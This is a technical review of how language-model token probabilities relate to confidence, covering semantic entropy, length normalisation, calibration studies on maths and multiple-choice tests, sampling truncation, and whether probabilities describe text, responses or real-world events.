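A count ratio's sample size is the number of times the context occurred. A model's probability for a new context draws on what the model learned from billions of other contexts, and there is no standard way to convert that into an equivalent number of observations.

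Without a sample size, the usual formula for a margin of error does not apply, and the softmax gives only one number per token. A partial substitute is to train several models that differ only in their randomness and measure how much they disagree. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, studied this disagreement using runs of the same model and, in some families, pairs of closely related models. Averaging the models' logits lowers the loss by an amount equal to a measure of their disagreement. But the average still contains any error that all the models share, and their disagreement cannot reveal it, just as repeating a poll with the same faulty phone list would not reveal the fault.

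In these results, doubling model size reduced the disagreement by about 5% to 13%, depending on the model family. The shared error fell faster, by about 11% to 20%, though this figure depends on an estimate of the entropy of language. Disagreement therefore makes up a larger share of the total error in larger models, but never all of it. Someone using a commercial model can usually examine only one training run.

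The poll's 52% is also a plain proportion, so everyone who calculates it from the same responses gets the same number. Two language models trained on the same text can give different probabilities for the same context, depending on their design, size and training run. In this respect, their probabilities are more like the predictions of a statistical regression, which depend on the equation the analyst chose. Aboulalaâ notes that a given transformer generally cannot produce the true distribution, so even unlimited text would lead only to the closest distribution it can produce.

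### Varied text or missing knowledge

A token may have a probability of 50% because the text could continue in several ways, or because the model has not learned how it continues. The first is called aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a Swedish lake. After "Vänern is", many continuations are natural, and more training would not remove that variety. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", far fewer are natural, and a model that splits its probability between "Sweden" and "Finland" has not learned a fact. One prediction can contain both kinds of uncertainty, since an informed writer might also continue with "the European Union".

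Cross-entropy is the sum of entropy and KL divergence. The entropy measures how varied the text is, and the KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true share of each possible next token. Calculating either one requires the true shares, but the model supplies only its own probabilities.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that no formula applied to those probabilities can get around this. One of their questions asks for the name of one princess in the film *Frozen*. From text counts of 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, they estimate true shares of 67% and 33%. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has a KL divergence of zero. If it gives the same probabilities to the two possible answers to another question, and only the 33% answer is correct, the KL divergence is 1.1. For any prediction over $K$ options, the true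 distribution could match the prediction exactly, or it could lie entirely on the option with the lowest predicted probability. That probability is at most $1/K$, so the divergence in the second case is at least $\ln K$.

A probability can be an accurate frequency and still leave out relevant information. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe a predictor that ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency in the language. If "the" makes up 5% of all tokens, the predictor gives it 5% everywhere, which matches how often "the" occurs overall but not how likely it is in a particular sentence.

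The ambiguity makes probabilities less useful for finding wrong answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 539 questions that have one correct answer with matched versions that accept several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." It tests 16 uncertainty scores on five models and measures how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one. All 16 scores did worse when several answers were acceptable. For example, the ranking result for the probability of the model's whole answer fell from 0.58 to 0.42.

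Separating uncertainty due to missing knowledge from uncertainty due to variety in the text takes information from outside the probabilities. Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. Where a small model was uncertain and a much larger one was nearly certain, they attributed the small model's uncertainty to missing knowledge. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise these cases from the small model's internal vectors alone. On Wikipedia articles newer than the models' training text, it ranked a case of missing knowledge above a case of variety more than 90% of the time. Leaving out borderline cases made the task easier, but the cases compared had similar levels of uncertainty, so the classifier could not succeed just by measuring how uncertain the small model was. The small model's vectors therefore contained some information about why it was uncertain.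 The labels are only approximate, because gaps in knowledge that the larger model shares are counted as variety in the text.

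## From the probability of a token to the probability of an answer

The probabilities discussed so far each apply to one token in one position. A chat assistant's answer is often hundreds of tokens long, and a reader may want a single number for the model's confidence in the whole answer. Researchers compute that number in several ways, which can give very different results for the same answer.

### The probability of a string

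To find the probability that a model writes a particular string, we multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the context $x$ and the tokens already written:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(s_i \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

Equivalently, the logprob of the string is the sum of its tokens' logprobs. This sum should include the logprob of the special token that ends the answer. Otherwise, the probability computed for "Paris" would include every longer answer that starts with that word.

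Each token's probability is at most one, so multiplying in another token can only lower a string's probability or leave it unchanged. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. A hundred such tokens give about 0.00003, even though each token was highly probable given the ones before it. A tiny probability is therefore normal for a long text and is weak evidence that anything is wrong with it.

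For the same reason, a program that samples at random will almost never write the most probable long string. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. In 20 flips, the most probable sequence is all heads, but its probability is only 0.08%. The sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads are each less probable, but there are more than 130,000 of them, with a combined probability of over 53%.

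### One answer in several wordings

Suppose a model can answer "What is the capital of France?" in four ways:

| Answer | Probability of the string | Meaning | Probability of the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 | Paris | 0.80 |
| It's Paris | 0.25 | Paris | 0.80 |
| The capital is Paris | 0.15 | Paris | 0.80 |
| Rome | 0.20 | Rome | 0.20 |

No single string has more than 0.40, but three of them give the same answer. The probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum over all the strings that express it:

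$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

Semantic confidence is this sum for the most probable meaning, here 0.80. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, argue that this is the number most users need. If a model's probability is split only between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", the uncertainty doesn't matter to the person asking. Answers with a semantic confidence of 0.80 are right 80% of the time only if semantic confidence is well calibrated.

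A wrong answer can also rank first when the right answer's probability is split among several wordings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in multiple-choice tests that compare the probabilities of the options' exact texts. If the right option is "computer" but the model puts much of its probability on "PC", which is not an option, a wrong option may score higher than "computer".

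*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this cannot happen when all the strings outside the list of options have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. If the options above were "Paris" and "Rome", the gap would be 0.20 and the other strings would have 0.40, so the condition would not be met. "Paris" would still be the right choice, because that 0.40 belongs to other ways of saying Paris. If it belonged to other ways of saying Rome, the meaning Rome would have a total of 0.60, but the string "Rome" would still score lower than "Paris".

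The way probability is split between phrases with the same meaning can change with the prompt. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a clinical example in which "urgent review" has a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. When the prompt is reworded without adding information, the probabilities become 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but the total for the shared meaning remains 0.60. This total depends on which phrases count as equivalent, so Dixon recommends fixing the groups in advance and testing them on new cases.

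### Scores from a single answer

An answer can be worded in too many ways to list, so practical scores often use only the tokens of the one answer the model wrote. The table compares four such scores on three invented answers.

| Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Lowest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens at 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 tokens at 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
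| 19 tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The product is the probability that the model writes exactly this string. It works for comparing answers of similar length, but it heavily penalises long ones, as the first two rows show.

The geometric mean removes this penalty by taking the $n$th root of the product, which is the same as averaging the logprobs and exponentiating the result. Researchers call this length normalisation. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) write in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that it amounts to assuming that long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones. They found that it had some practical success but little theoretical justification.

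The length-normalised figure is also no longer the probability of sampling the answer, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) points out. That paper recommends the product of the token probabilities for short answers and their geometric mean for long ones. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) warns that dividing by length can overcorrect and penalise short answers. This may happen because a full sentence contains many easily predicted tokens that raise its average, while a one-word answer has none.

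Answer length can also distort tests of these scores. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found that several automatic methods of grading answers favour certain lengths. A confidence score that mostly tracks length can then look better or worse than it is. Grading with a language model caused the least length bias.

An average can hide a single bad step. In the third row of the table, the arithmetic mean is 0.95 even though one token had a probability of 0.1. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) makes this argument about long chains of reasoning, where many high-confidence tokens can mask a low-confidence passage. One remedy is to average confidence over a sliding window and score the whole text by the lowest window average.

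Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested this remedy with windows of 2,048 tokens, on 16 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems. The score mostly measured a solution's length. Ranking the solutions by length alone worked at least as well, and after accounting for length, the score carried no information about correctness. A longer text has more windows, so its lowest-scoring window tends to score lower by chance. The study used only one small reasoning model, so the result may not hold for others.

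A token may also have a low probability because the same point could be worded differently. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) found that common low-probability tokens included "Okay", "Alright" and "Just", which could be replaced without affecting the reasoning. Others, such as "confuse" and "misunderstood", expressed doubt. The 10% of tokens with the lowest probabilities separated correct from incorrect solutions best, which is a reason not to rely on the single lowest one.

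For multiple-choice questions, a program can avoid long strings by comparing the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token. Each answer then has only one wording. But the model may begin with "I believe" or "Sure", and even if it begins with a letter, that letter may not be its answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is "A" but the answer is C.

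In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the answer letter with the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its written answer. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the two differed in 9% to 51% of cases across six post-trained models. The model with the largest mismatch, Llama 2 7B, scored 41.0% when graded on its written answers and 34.9% when graded on first tokens. On opinion questions its mismatch reached 66%, partly because it often refused to answer. Larger models had smaller mismatches, so these figures may overstate the problem for current models. But if a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the first token is part of the reasoning rather than the answer.

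### A comparison on mathematics problems

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compares six scores on five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models solved word problems from three collections, writing out their working and then a final number. Four of the scores are the arithmetic and geometric means of the token probabilities from the original response, taken over either the whole response or only the final number.

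The other two scores need extra passes through the model. For p(True), a second prompt contains the model's answer and asks for a judgment of "True" or "False". The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". The dropout score measures how much the predictions for the final number vary when the model processes the same response several times, with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off each time.

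Ma and colleagues grouped responses by confidence and took the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers. The average gap is the expected calibration error, where 0 is perfect. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Score | GSM8K (82% correct) | SVAMP (83% correct) | GSMHard (35% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, whole response | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.457 |
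| Geometric mean, whole response | 0.117 | 0.170 | 0.320 |
| Arithmetic mean, final number | 0.166 | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| Geometric mean, final number | 0.165 | 0.171 | 0.615 |
| p(True) | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.333 |
| Dropout | 0.149 | 0.095 | 0.152 |

The probability of the final number is a poor guide to whether the answer is right, because the number usually follows from the working. If the working contains a mistake, the model can be almost certain of the wrong number. For the two Qwen3 models, the error of the final-number scores was almost equal to the share of wrong answers. One of them got 19.0% of GSMHard wrong and had an error of 0.190, which is what 100% confidence in every answer would produce.

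The arithmetic mean over the whole response did better than both final-number scores in all 15 combinations of model and problem set. Average token probabilities tended to rise during correct responses and fall during incorrect ones, so the probabilities in the working help indicate whether a response is correct.

Some of the low errors are probably coincidental, though, because an average token probability doesn't have to match the rate of correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% on GSM8K to 35% on GSMHard, while the error of the arithmetic mean rose from 0.05 to 0.46. This suggests that the mean stayed near 0.8 on both datasets and happened to be close to the accuracy on GSM8K.

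On GSMHard, the dropout score had the lowest error for all five models. But it needs about five passes, and Ma and colleagues tuned the dropout rate separately for each model and problem set. On the two easier problem sets, a whole-response mean was the best score in eight of the ten combinations of model and problem set.

Ma and colleagues did not test the plain product. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared summed and averaged logprobs on multiple-choice science questions. For an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model, the calibration error was 0.58 with sums and 0.38 with averages. For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, it was 0.13 with both. Asking each model to check its own answer lowered the error to 0.32 to 0.34 for DeepSeek and 0.06 to 0.08 for Phi-2.

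### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

None of these scores adds up the different wordings of an answer. Kuhn and colleagues estimate the probability of a meaning by asking the same question repeatedly:

1. The program samples several answers from the model.
2. A second language model checks pairs of answers. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, given the question.
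3. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group.

They summarise the result as semantic entropy, the entropy of the probabilities of the meanings:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

Semantic entropy is zero when every answer means the same thing, and it grows as the probability spreads over more meanings. In the Paris example, the entropy over the four strings is 1.32, but the semantic entropy is 0.50.

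Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and task, with ten sampled answers per question. They measured how often a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over length-normalised strings and 0.698 for a version of p(True).

A simpler version uses the share of sampled answers in each group instead of token probabilities, so it also works for services that report no logprobs. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well. But ten samples give only a rough estimate of any one probability. If the true semantic confidence is 80%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points.

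Semantic entropy detects answers that vary from one attempt to the next. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that sometimes names the right target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar wrong one. If a model repeats a common misconception every time, its semantic entropy is low and the error goes undetected. Questions with several right answers can also cause false alarms, as they can with other uncertainty scores.

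The grouping can also fail. In one test, some answers gave the year a television service launched and others gave the exact date. The program treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their own program's decisions by hand and found that about 93% were right on one set of questions and 96% on another.

Long texts need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into separate claims, generated questions about each claim, and sampled new answers. Another drawback is the computation needed to compare answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that the number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of samples. Kuhn and colleagues considered this computation small next to that of generating the answers, because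 their comparison model was much smaller than the main one.

### When the text comes from a different distribution

When a program removes unlikely tokens before sampling, it rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, so the string formula no longer gives the chance of seeing an answer. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold $p$, so it keeps more tokens when the probability is more spread out.

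In the toy example, where "Paris" had 93.0% and "Lyon" 4.6%, top-k sampling with $k = 2$ keeps only the two cities and raises "Paris" to 95.3%. Top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$ keeps only "Paris", which then has a probability of 100%.

The difference accumulates over a string. If the most probable token has probability 0.9 at each of twenty steps, top-p sampling with $p = 0.8$ produces that string every time, although its reported probability is 0.12. Herbold and Lemmerich argue that changing the temperature effectively changes the language model, and the same reasoning applies to truncation. They note that researchers still understand little about how sampling settings affect estimates of uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues sampled with $k = 50$ and $p = 0.9$, so their groups of answers reflect a truncated distribution.

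Reported logprobs may not include these changes. By default, vLLM, a program for running open-weight models, reports logprobs from before temperature, top-k and top-p are applied. It could therefore list "Lyon" at 4.6% even when the sampling settings prevent that token from being chosen. A developer can configure vLLM to report the probabilities used for sampling instead.

### Why programs cut off unlikely tokens

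A model learns from human-written text, but when generating, it builds on its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studies how this affects long texts. It compares the entropy of a model's predictions during generation with the model's cross-entropy on human text. The two should match if the model's uncertainty about its own text reflects how well it predicts human text.

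They tested base models from four families, with about 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles, stories and programming solutions. Each model continued 5,000 openings for up to 1,024 tokens. Cross-entropy on human text stayed level or fell slightly from one token to the next, but entropy per step kept rising on the models' own text. Text becomes incoherent when entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

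Larger models did little to solve this for ordinary prose. The gap between entropy and cross-entropy shrank roughly in proportion to model size raised to the power −0.05 for articles and stories, and −0.3 for code. At those rates, making a model 140 times as large would shrink the gap by about 22% for prose and 77% for code.

Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model of rare tokens. It assumes that a text goes off course once the language model samples a token that appeared only once in training. More training data makes this less likely, but in prose the probability falls very slowly because a larger collection also contains new rare words. Code has fewer rare tokens. The predicted rates were close to the measured ones, though three datasets are too few to establish the link firmly.

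Removing unlikely tokens prevents many of these accidents but reduces variety. If a human writer uses a removed token, the trimmed distribution gives that text a probability of zero. Cao and colleagues found a milder form of this trade-off when they lowered the temperature. Entropy fell, but the models predicted human text less well.

The trade-off can be avoided in theory. Cao and colleagues proved that a program could correct a model's entropy without making its predictions worse if it could estimate how uncertain the rest of the text would become after each possible token. Their procedure is too slow to use. Ahmed and Singh developed a faster method that looks a limited number of tokens ahead and makes a token less likely if high entropy would follow. In their tests on creative writing, summaries and mathematics, it did better than top-k and top-p sampling.

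## Whether a probability describes text, a response or the world

Adding up the probabilities of an answer's different wordings gives the probability that a model will express that meaning, such as the 80% for "Paris" in the earlier example. This probability still describes what the model will write. Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer usually wants an event probability, the chance that something is true or will happen.

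In their ICML position paper *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) distinguish three things that a probability could describe: how text continues, which response is best, and how likely an event is. They argue that researchers often mistake one for another. Even a perfect model would need a different number for each, so we can't judge whether a probability is right until we know which one it should describe.

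### Three right answers for one coin

Suppose a bent coin lands heads in 60% of tosses, and a model gives a probability to "heads" as the next word after "The coin landed on".

If the probability describes text, it should equal the share of texts in which writers continue with "heads". That share could easily differ from 60%, because writers may mention heads more readily than tails. Suppose it is 75%. Wagner and Abend cite a 2025 experiment by Gupta and colleagues in which models favoured heads even when the prompt described the coin as fair.

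Suppose the model has to predict unseen tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and gets a point for each correct prediction. Always answering "heads" earns a point on 60% of tosses. Answering "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" 40% of the time earns a point on only 52%, because $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. The best policy is therefore to give the answer "heads" a probability of 100%.

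| What the probability describes | Question it answers | Right value for "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Text | How often do writers put "heads" here? | 75% |
| Response | Which prediction is most often correct? | 100% |
| Event | How often does the coin land heads? | 60% |

A small change to a prompt can change which row gives the right probability. Wagner and Abend discuss the fragment "The keys to the cabinet", which a writer might continue with "are" or, by mistake, with "is". In 2023, Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy compared a model's probabilities after the bare fragment with its probabilities after a prompt that quoted the fragment and asked which word was most likely to follow. They assumed that a perfect model would give the same probabilities both times. Wagner and Abend disagree. If 90% of writers continue with "are", the model should give "are" a probability of 90% after the bare fragment.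 After the question, it should give "are" a probability close to 100%, because "are" is the correct answer. A difference between the two results therefore doesn't prove that the model is flawed.

The same reasoning applies to factual questions. Suppose a model's best guess at someone's date of birth has a 30% chance of being right. If the aim is to be correct as often as possible, the model should give that date every time. Its probability of writing the date would then be 100%, even though the date has only a 30% chance of being right. The model could express its doubt by adding "but I'm not sure", without giving other dates more often.

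Wagner and Abend conclude that many reports that models are overconfident rest on a "category error". Researchers compared the probability of a response with how often the response was correct, but a model that always gives its best guess should show a gap between the two.

### When text matches the world

According to Wagner and Abend, a text probability equals an event probability when the writer has seen the outcome and always reports it faithfully. They also assume, for simplicity, that each outcome can be expressed in only one way. If every text about the bent coin came from such writers, "heads" would appear in 60% of them, and a model that had learned the text frequencies would also have learned how often the coin lands heads.

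A short formula shows what happens when writers leave some outcomes out. Let $p_y$ be the probability of outcome $y$, and let $r_y$ be the share of cases in which a writer who saw $y$ mentions it. Among the texts that mention an outcome, the share that mention $y$ is

$$\frac{p_y\, r_y}{\sum_k p_k\, r_k}$$

If writers report every heads but only half of the tails, "heads" makes up $0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2)$, or 75%, of the reports, as in the table. If they report all outcomes at the same rate, even one below 100%, the rate cancels and the share equals $p_y$, provided that nobody misreports what they saw.

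Ordinary writing breaks this condition because people tend to leave out what their readers already know. Wagner and Abend cite a 2021 study by Paik and colleagues, which found that language models were biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. If 95 of every 100 bananas were yellow and 5 were green, and writers mentioned the colour of 2% of the yellow ones and 60% of the green ones, the text would contain 3 mentions of green for every 1.9 mentions of yellow. A model that had learned this text perfectly would give "green" a probability of 61%, and more text by the same writers would not correct this.

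A true statement can also have a low probability because it competes with other true statements. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, give the example "A computer is not an airplane". The sentence is true, but SmolLM2-135M, a very small open model, gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.55%, since there are many other things that a computer is not. It gave the same word about 0.003% in "A computer is an airplane". The word got a higher probability in the true sentence than in the false one, but neither figure estimates the chance that the sentence is true. Richardson and colleagues therefore adjust each probability for the number of plausible continuations, which they estimate at 53 in the negative sentence and 61 in the positive one.

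Questions about the future break the condition in another way, because the writer has not seen the outcome. The probabilities would match the event only if the writer's belief were correct and the writer chose answers at random in proportion to that belief. Someone who thought heads had a 60% chance would have to predict tails 40% of the time. People sometimes do predict this way, but it makes them less accurate than always predicting the more likely outcome.

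Asking a model a question usually prompts a best guess. A developer might write "What country is Madrid the capital of?", add the answer "Spain", and then ask the same about Paris. The example implies that the next question will also get the best available answer. Post-training strengthens this tendency because developers reward individual responses, so a model would maximise its reward by always giving the highest-reward response. In practice, they also penalise the model for moving too far from the pretrained model, which helps explain why it still gives some probability to other responses.

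Matching the opinions of a population does not solve the problem either. Wagner and Abend imagine a model whose answers about the shape of the Earth follow a 2022 survey of American adults, with roughly 80% for round, 10% for flat and 10% for "not sure". The model would confidently tell about one user in ten that the Earth is flat, without mentioning that anyone disagrees. The survey measures what people believe, and the scientific evidence does not support a 10% chance that the Earth is flat. Wagner and Abend would prefer every user to get the same answer, describing that evidence and mentioning that a minority rejects it.

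The share of people who hold a view can also underestimate the chance that it is right. Suppose each of 101 judges independently has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. About 60% of them will give the right answer, but the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Real judges often share the same sources and mistakes, so the majority's advantage over a single judge is usually smaller.

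Some text, such as an exam's answer key, comes close to meeting the condition, because the person who writes it normally knows the answers and includes all of them. If a model predicts answer keys well, the answers it gives a probability of 70% would therefore be correct 70% of the time. This fits with evidence that base models can be well calibrated on exam questions, even though their probabilities describe only text.

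### Tests with a known probability

For most questions, nobody knows the true probability of the event, but in games of chance it can be calculated. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts that describe such games. In one, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model has to supply the colour of the marble he takes out. The chance of red is just over 50%, but OpenAI's GPT-4o gave it a probability of 99.7%.

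They tested twelve models from 2024 or earlier on about 165,000 marble problems and 34,000 word problems, such as which species of tree in a grove was struck by lightning. They added together the probabilities of variants like "red" and "Red" to reduce the effect of an answer's probability being split across wordings. They scored each model by the distance between its probabilities and the correct ones, where 0 is perfect, and compared the post-trained models with two simple rules.

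| Rule or model | Marbles | Word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Always 70% on the more numerous option | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Always 100% on the more numerous option | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The 70% rule beat every model on both sets, even though it doesn't use the exact numbers. On the word problems, no model did better than the rule that puts all the probability on the more numerous option. The GPT models' scores on these problems are poor partly because they gave much of their probability to words other than the listed options. On the marbles, GPT-4o put nearly all its probability on the two colours, so its error came from how it divided the probability between them.

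Wagner and Abend's distinction explains some of these results. Giving red a probability of 99.7% is close to the best policy for guessing the marble's colour, and the GPT models mostly favoured the more numerous colour. However, Lovering and colleagues had instructed the post-trained models to match the numbers in the prompt, so a best guess did not fulfil the task.

Other answers would be bad guesses as well as bad probability estimates. When a prompt listed purple first and white second, GPT-4o-mini put most of its probability on purple for all 100 pairs of numbers, although white was the more numerous colour in half of them. With white listed first, it usually favoured the more numerous colour. Llama 3.1 8B often chose whichever colour came second. The base models also did worse on the marbles when one number was much more common in ordinary text than the other, while the GPT models tended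 to do better.

The base models spread their probability more widely than the post-trained versions, whose entropy on the marble problems was 0.50 bits lower on average. The correct probabilities have an average entropy of 0.81 bits. But many base models assigned less than half of their probability to the two colours, so they were not a reliable alternative.

When someone asks a model for a random choice, such as a coin flip, there is no best guess, because "heads" and "tails" are equally good responses. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten such requests and told them to reply only with the result. Each request had a plain version and a version that asked for a fair or random choice. The table shows the average probability of the answer the model gave to the second version.

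| Request | Right probability | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 50% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Roll a six-sided die | 16.7% | 92.4% | 59.3% |
| Pick a playing card | 1.9% | 13% | 99.4% |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 2.6% | 20% | 40% |

Every answer was a possible outcome, but both models always flipped heads and always rolled a 4. Asking for a random choice sometimes helped. It reduced GPT-4.1's probability for its chosen Shakespeare play from 66% to 20%, but raised DeepSeek's probability for its chosen playing card, nearly always the seven of hearts, from about 60% to 99.4%. Toney-Wails and Wails collected only five answers per prompt, so the averages are rough, but the coin results are too extreme for the small sample to matter much. In separate conversations, both models could explain the correct odds.

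A model's output can also have roughly the right proportions overall even when its next-token probabilities don't match them at any single step. Gu and colleagues (2026), in *D-Models and E-Models*, asked eight models to write long lists of numbers drawn from a given distribution. In one task, the number 4 was supposed to make up 20% of the list and each of the other eight digits 10%. Four of the models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B, typically put more than 90% of their probability on a single digit at each step. Yet the share of each digit in their finished lists was off by only 2.4 percentage points on average.

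This is possible because each prediction depends on the list so far. After writing a 4, a model might be almost certain to write a 7 next and then a 1, yet the whole list can still have the right proportions. At individual steps, these four models' probabilities were off by an average of 17 percentage points per digit. The other four models, including GPT-4o and Mistral Small, had a smaller average error of 9.5 points, but they still favoured one digit too strongly. A developer who read the probabilities at one step could not recover the 20% from either group of models.

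### Correcting the token probabilities

In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether training can close this gap. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small post-trained model from 2024. When a prompt described a coin that lands heads with a probability of 0.5%, the model gave "heads" a probability of 67.8%. Yet for five of six common types of distribution, it correctly named the type and parameters described in the prompt in at least 90% of cases.

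Changing the temperature cannot fix such an error, because "heads" would remain more likely than "tails" at every setting. Arabi and colleagues also tested 100 other distributions, using the right answer to choose the best temperature for each. This removed only 19% of the error that remained after subtracting the amount expected by chance in a finite sample.

Ordinary rewards do not help either, since they score one response at a time and "heads" is a valid result of any coin flip. Arabi and colleagues therefore designed a reward that depends on a group of responses:

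1. The model answers the same prompt 64 times.
2. For each answer, the training program calculates how often the other 63 responses gave the same outcome.
3. The reward is twice the outcome's target probability minus twice that share.

Suppose 43 of the 64 answers are "heads" and the target for "heads" is 0.5%. Each "heads" answer matches 42 of the other 63, or 67%, so its reward is about −1.32. Each "tails" answer matches 20 of the other 63, or 32%, against a target of 99.5%, so its reward is about +1.36. Training then makes "tails" more likely.

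After training, the model's probability for "heads" fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, still eight times the correct value. The error fell by 36% on types of distribution absent from its training data, and the model's scores on two general tests barely changed. Direct training can therefore bring token probabilities much closer to a distribution described in the prompt, at least in a small model.

All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. GPT-6 Astra does not provide logprobs, so repeating the tests on it would require sampling many answers and counting the outcomes.

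### Writing the probability in the answer

Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to write the event probability in its answer, for example "There is a 60% chance of heads." This form of verbalised confidence, which they call second-order prediction, removes the conflict between the best response and the event probability. If the model is asked which side will land up, the best answer is always "heads", even though the chance of heads is only 60%. Asking how likely heads is makes "60%" the best answer, so exaggerating the probability would not improve accuracy, although the model still needs a correct estimate of the coin's bias.

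A probability that a model writes in its response refers directly to the event, so it doesn't matter how many ways there are to word the outcome. For a random choice such as a coin flip, a model could write that each side has a 50% chance and leave the flip to an ordinary random number generator.

This recommendation is stronger in one version of the paper than in another. The abstract of *Express Your Doubts* on the ICML website calls written probabilities "the only theoretically sound method". In the May 2026 text, the abstract calls them "a theoretically sound method", and the introduction allows for a separate program trained to estimate probabilities. The milder claim is easier to defend because a developer can also measure how a model's token probabilities relate to real outcomes and correct for the difference.

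Many developers would reply that token probabilities are useful even if they do not equal event probabilities. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy did fairly well at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. This does not contradict Wagner and Abend's argument. If a model always gave its best guess a probability of 100%, its probabilities could not be used to rank its answers, but real models often spread probability more widely when they are likely to be wrong. A developer can find the least reliable answers from the ranking alone, but needs accurate probabilities to decide whether a 5% risk is acceptable.

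Dixon found a case in which probabilities calculated from a model's possible phrases did better than probabilities the same model wrote out. For each of 200 short market records, the model had to judge whether conditions favoured taking risks, avoiding them, or neither clearly, or whether there was too little information to tell. The calculated probabilities led to the reference answer in 88.5% of cases, and the written ones in 81.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 1 to 13 percentage points.

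However, people had checked the reference answers against written definitions and the evidence in each record, without using later market movements. The test therefore measured agreement with their considered judgement. This is good evidence that phrase probabilities can help choose the best response, but weaker evidence that they measure the chance of an event.

Dixon's second experiment did have exact probabilities, calculated from a known statistical process with three possible states. The entropy of the model's raw word probabilities had almost no correlation with the true uncertainty. After Dixon fitted a correction on 240 scenarios with known answers, the correlation was 0.74, so the word probabilities contained useful information, but not in a form that anyone could read directly. The word probabilities also depended on the layout of the prompt. For two small OpenAI models, moving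 the evidence ahead of the definitions changed the result by more than a preset margin in 29% and 19% of cases.

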